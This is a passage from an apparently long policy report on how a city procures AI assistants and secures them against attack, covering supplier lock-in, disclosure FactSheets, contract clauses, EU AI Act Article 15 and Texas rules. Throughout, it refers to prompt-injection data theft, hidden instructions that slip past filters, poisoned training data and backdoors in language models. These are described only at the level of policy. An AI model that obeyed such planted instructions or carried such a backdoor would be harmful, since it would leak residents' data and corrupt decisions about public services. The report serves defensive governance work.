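The data a city needs to inspect depends on the attack. Eastmere's own staff can find a planted page in the knowledge base or false complaints in the city's records. But without the supplier's logs, the city may be unable to detect data theft through an assistant, as in the ShadowLeak tests.

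Backdoors are different, because even full access to a model does not reliably expose them. The contractor may not have that access either. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people from AI suppliers and public bodies for *Disclosure or Marketing?*. Many suppliers had built their products on another company's model and said they could not describe its training data because they had never seen it. Eastmere's contractor could answer every question honestly and still be unable to tell the city anything about the pretraining data, and the same would be true of a new contractor that used the same model.

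A city can also test a system from outside. New York's auditors found MyCity's inconsistent answers by asking it questions, and Eastmere could run its 200 checked applications through the assistant every month. A sudden drop in accuracy would show that something had changed, but the city would need the logs and a record of updates to tell whether the cause was an attack, a model update or an ordinary fault. The monthly test would also miss a hidden instruction that affects only one landlord's letters.

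Dependence on one supplier makes attacks harder to trace and some thefts harder to notice. But access to logs helps only if someone reads them, as Mountain View found with its licence plate cameras, so a city that switched supplier without assigning anyone to do this would be no better off.

### One flaw in many cities

Shared software does not spread every attack equally.

| Attack | How far it reaches | Who has to repair it |
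|---|---|---|
| False complaints in a city's training data | One city, unless the supplier trains one model on several cities' data | The city, with its contractor |
| A false page in a knowledge base | One city | The city |
| Files uploaded through a badly designed form | Every customer with that form | The form's supplier |
| A hidden instruction that gets past a filter | Potentially every customer with the same model and filter | The contractor or the product's supplier |
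| A backdoor in a language model | Every customer whose inputs contain the trigger | The model's developer |

Even where an attack does spread, sharing software does not by itself raise a city's own risk. Suppose 100 cities use 100 different products, and each product has a 2 per cent chance of a serious attack each year. Attackers will hit two cities in an average year, and more than seven only about once in a thousand years. If all 100 cities use one product with the same 2 per cent chance, the average is still two cities a year, but attackers hit no cities in 49 years out of 50 and all 100 in the other year. That year would be much worse for a state security team or a supplier's support staff, because every city would need help at once.

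The 2 per cent chance would probably change, however. If an attack costs a criminal $50,000 to develop and earns $2,000 per city, nobody will develop it for Eastmere alone, but using it against 100 cities could earn $200,000. Small cities that were once not worth attacking would become worthwhile targets. The supplier can also spread the cost of security across its customers. If each city pays $10,000 a year towards security, 100 cities can fund a small permanent team, while one city can only hire a consultant for a few days.

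The strongest reply to the worry about shared flaws is that a supplier can protect many governments at once, as Granicus did when it blocked public access to uploaded documents. Suppose a shared supplier repairs a flaw for everyone in two days, while cities with separate products take 30 days on average. At the 2 per cent rate, an average of two cities a year would be exposed in either case, for a combined 4 days with the shared product and 60 days with separate products. Attackers would have to succeed against the shared product 15 times as often to cancel out its advantage.

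These numbers are invented, and real repairs have often taken much longer than two days. EchoLeak took about four months to fix and GeminiJack up to five. Customers could not repair either flaw themselves, and the public learned the details of EchoLeak only after the fix. Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed is sensible because an announcement would also inform attackers, but customers then cannot decide whether to switch the product off. Fast repair also does little to stop a theft that takes seconds.

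A supplier's ability to update every customer at once is a target for attackers. The destructive prompt in Amazon Q reached customers in an official update. A city that delays updates would have avoided it but would also wait longer for fixes.

Using several suppliers limits how much one flaw can affect, but it creates more connections to defend. If every product exchanges data with every other, three products have three connections and six have fifteen. Each connection needs its own login details and can carry a hidden instruction from one product to the next. Buying everything from one company does not remove the problem, since most of the Copilot weaknesses involved a connection to another Microsoft service.

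### Whether a city that could leave would be safer

When a supplier repairs its product centrally, a locked-in city gets the same repair as a customer that is free to leave. Few cloud customers in the UK switch provider in any year, yet Microsoft fixed all five Copilot weaknesses. Researchers who intended to publish the flaws probably put more pressure on the company than any single city could have.

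Lock-in matters more for work that a contractor has done for one city. If Eastmere wants its assistant to pass on a narrow form instead of a free-text summary, it is the only customer asking for that change. The contractor can quote a high price or delay the work until next year, and the city can put real pressure on it only by threatening to leave.

A city may also want a model that is more resistant to attacks. If Eastmere faced 100 attacks a year like those in the municipal experiment, switching from the least resistant model tested there to the most resistant would prevent about 13 of them.

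The city can change models without changing contractors if the contractor agrees. Under the earlier estimate for Eastmere, adjusting and testing the prompts would cost $110,000, while leaving the contractor would cost $600,000. Over five years, at a discount rate of 4 per cent, changing only the model would pay for itself if each successful attack cost the city about $1,900 or more. Leaving the contractor for this reason alone would pay for itself only if each attack cost about $10,400 or more. A contractor that refuses to change the model can therefore keep the city on a weak one even when a change would be worthwhile.

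The benefit of switching is less certain than this calculation suggests, because a model's ranking can depend on the test, as it did for the GPT-5.6 models. A city should try a new model on its own documents before paying to move. The next version of its current model may also perform as well as the new one.

### Who would defend the system instead

The case against dependence assumes that a city could do some of the supplier's security work. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide based on interviews with 19 US city employees, reports that local governments lack expertise in the particular risks of AI. Many cities review AI with the procedures they use for ordinary software, which the guide warns were not designed for systems whose behaviour even their developers cannot fully predict. It lists data poisoning among the new risks. It also found that responsibility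 was often unclear for purchases below the price at which a formal review begins, so a cheap chatbot could reach the public without anyone asking about attacks.

The interviews show a shortage of AI knowledge, but they do not measure the number of security staff. They also add little to what Johnson and colleagues found, because the two teams overlap and appear to have used the same interviews.

*Building AI Governance in Municipalities from the Ground Up* (Sieber, Brandusescu and van Geuns, 2026) finds that Canadian municipalities outsource much of their AI because they have few resources to develop it themselves. One exception was London, Ontario, which in 2020 developed its own model to predict who was at risk of chronic homelessness. The city chose a method that let staff see which data had most influenced a prediction, and it published the code, so the model had the openness that critics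 of suppliers ask for. But the city depended on one employee to keep the model running, and both maintenance and oversight faltered when that person left.

American cities have also lost some of their shared security help. Federal funding for the Center for Internet Security's threat-sharing centre ended on 30 September 2025, and the centre began charging for membership. The cities with the fewest security staff probably also find the new fee hardest to pay.

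A city that hosts an open model can scan the model's files and keep complete logs. It also has to check where the model came from, because anyone can alter an open model and publish the result under a similar name. MITRE's *SAFE-AI*, a framework for choosing security controls, counts an AI system's dependence on its data and training among the things attackers can exploit. A downloaded model was still trained by somebody else on data the city has not seen. The city can confirm that its copy matches the developer's original, but this would not reveal a backdoor already in the original.

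For a city like Eastmere, a large supplier is probably better than the city's own staff at fixing flaws in a standard product. The city still has to supervise whatever is specific to its own system, such as the agent's permissions, the contractor's settings and the documents in the knowledge base.

### What purchasing documents ask about security

A city that cannot do the supplier's security work can try to require it in the contract, but few contract terms seem to deal with security. For *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Only 3.0 per cent of the provisions addressed cybersecurity, while 77 per cent were standard boilerplate. These are state contracts, and the figures don't measure the quality of the provisions, so a contract could match the average and still have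 excellent security terms.

State contracts matter to cities because of cooperative purchasing, in which one government negotiates a contract that others can join. Joining saves a small city the cost of running its own competition, but if the contract lacks a security clause, every government that joins lacks it too. Some of the contracts last a decade or more, so a city could be bound by terms written without hidden instructions in mind.

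The best-known American attempt to get more information from suppliers is the *FactSheet for AI Systems* from the GovAI Coalition, which was formed in 2023 and has more than 600 public bodies as members. The FactSheet asks suppliers how they trained a system, what data they used and what its default settings are. No law requires a supplier to fill it in, but suppliers that join the coalition's registry pledge to complete it and keep it up to date, and a city can make it a condition of a purchase.

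Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed FactSheets. Two of the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 3 for how much it disclosed. On training data, 22 of the 39 got the lowest score. One supplier wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". On performance, 21 gave no results, though 18 of those named a measure without giving a figure. Suppliers did much better at explaining what their products were for.

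A city that does not know where the training data came from cannot judge who might have poisoned it. The scores measure only the documents, so a company with a poor FactSheet may still have good security. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a FactSheet is complete, so an agency has to judge its accuracy itself. Kuehnert and colleagues advise local governments not to base technical evaluations on FactSheets. They do think the documents are useful for starting a conversation, since a buyer can follow up on vague answers.

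Suppliers have a reason to be vague, because the coalition publishes many of the FactSheets. Several told the researchers that competitors could use public-records laws to obtain whatever they wrote. A better reason is that a detailed public description of a filter would help people get around it. A city could instead ask to see test results in confidence, if its public-records law allows this. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, a state form that could serve as a model, asks when the supplier last had testers attack its AI, who did the testing, what critical flaws they found and whether the supplier has fixed them. It requires such testing for high-risk systems.

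The GovAI Coalition also offers a standard vendor agreement and a plan for responding to AI incidents, which governments may copy and edit. The agreement binds a supplier only if a city puts it into a signed contract. No public count shows how many cities have done so, or whether any has enforced it.

The EU's model clauses for buying AI are voluntary too. They turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into contract terms, and a lighter version covers other systems. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, which lists both the EU and the GovAI templates, warns that even the strictest contract is "not a failsafe" and that unrealistic demands can make negotiations fail. A supplier cannot honestly promise that its model will never follow a hidden instruction, but it can promise to report a successful attack within a day, keep the logs for a year and repeat the city's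 tests after every update.

*AI in City Hall* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, recommends that local governments check for a similar list of protections: notice of incidents, notice of changes to the model, a right to audit, and the return or deletion of data. It also advises cities to verify how the product is configured, because a protection in the contract does nothing if nobody has switched it on.

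### The EU AI Act's rule on poisoning and manipulation

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act goes further than any of these templates because it will be binding. It requires providers of high-risk systems to deal with security threats specific to AI, as Standard Intelligence's *AI Specific Threats* summarises. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not mention prompt injection by name, but a hidden instruction in an application seems to fit the last category.

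The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. A city that buys the system has other duties, such as human oversight. If the city develops a high-risk system itself, it becomes the provider and has to meet Article 15. For a small European city, this is another obstacle to leaving its supplier.

The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Eastmere's document-processing assistant would probably count if the city were in the EU, although the Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment. A chatbot that explains the rules to tenants would normally not be on the list, so Article 15 would not protect the people who rely on its answers.

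Nobody can say whether the article works, because it does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date covers uses such as benefits, and the later one AI built into regulated products. This amendment is separate from the proposed changes to the Data Act's rules on switching. A city that signs a contract before December 2027 can use the model clauses to get similar protection sooner.

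### Texas's rules for local governments

Most American state rules on AI in government, including California's and Washington's, apply mainly to state agencies, according to Jones Walker. Texas is an exception. Its *S.B. No. 1964*, in force since September 2025, requires local governments to adopt a code of ethics for AI and minimum standards for "heightened scrutiny" systems. The state's Department of Information Resources writes both.

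The standards must require an assessment of a system's known security risks before a government deploys it, and again after any material change to the system, its data or its intended use. This could help against poisoning. If Eastmere were in Texas and retrained its urgency-labeling system on a new batch of applications, the change in data could trigger a new assessment. But the law requires an assessment of known risks, which could miss a backdoor that nobody had found.

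It is also unclear which systems the standards cover. A heightened scrutiny system is one intended to make, or be a controlling factor in, a decision about access to a government service. Under the law, a factor is controlling if it can alter the outcome, as a false income in a summary can. But the law exempts systems intended for "a preparatory task", and summarising a file for an officer seems to be one. To avoid the paperwork, a city could argue that its assistant was exempt, although the municipal experiment shows that attackers can manipulate this kind of system.

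Texas adopted detailed rules in February 2026. One requires governments to be able to disable any AI system immediately, according to EdTX's *Texas K-12 AI Compliance Guide* (2026), which explains the rules to school districts. The guide traces this requirement to the section containing the code of ethics, so it presumably applies to cities as well. If so, a Texas city would need a working way to shut down its supplier's system. Eugene, Oregon, apparently had no such way to shut down its cameras.

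Texas has other AI laws that bind cities, but they do less about attacks. One requires governments to disclose some uses of AI and restricts social scoring and certain kinds of biometric identification. Another requires state and local employees to take annual AI awareness training. TML Risk Pool's *Artificial Intelligence Awareness Training* is a course for local governments that follows the state's standards. Training could help an officer recognise a suspicious document, but it could not help her spot text that is hidden from view.

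The evidence so far shows that Texas is carrying out the law, but it does not show that systems have become safer. The state had begun certifying training courses by May 2026, according to Industry Insider, a government technology publication. A state higher-education board has adopted a code of ethics, Treon reports in *Texas Higher Education Board Adopts AI Code of Ethics*, but the code covers only the board. No published figures show how many cities have adopted the standards. Cities must review their heightened scrutiny systems but have to send the review to the state only if asked, so the state might not notice if a city did nothing.

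Enforcement is weaker for cities than for state agencies. The attorney general can sue to stop a violation. If a supplier breaks the rules and ignores two notices, each with about 30 days to respond, a state agency may cancel its contract without owing anything further. The law does not mention local governments when it grants this right, so a Texas city that wants to leave a supplier over poor security has to write a right to cancel into its own contract.
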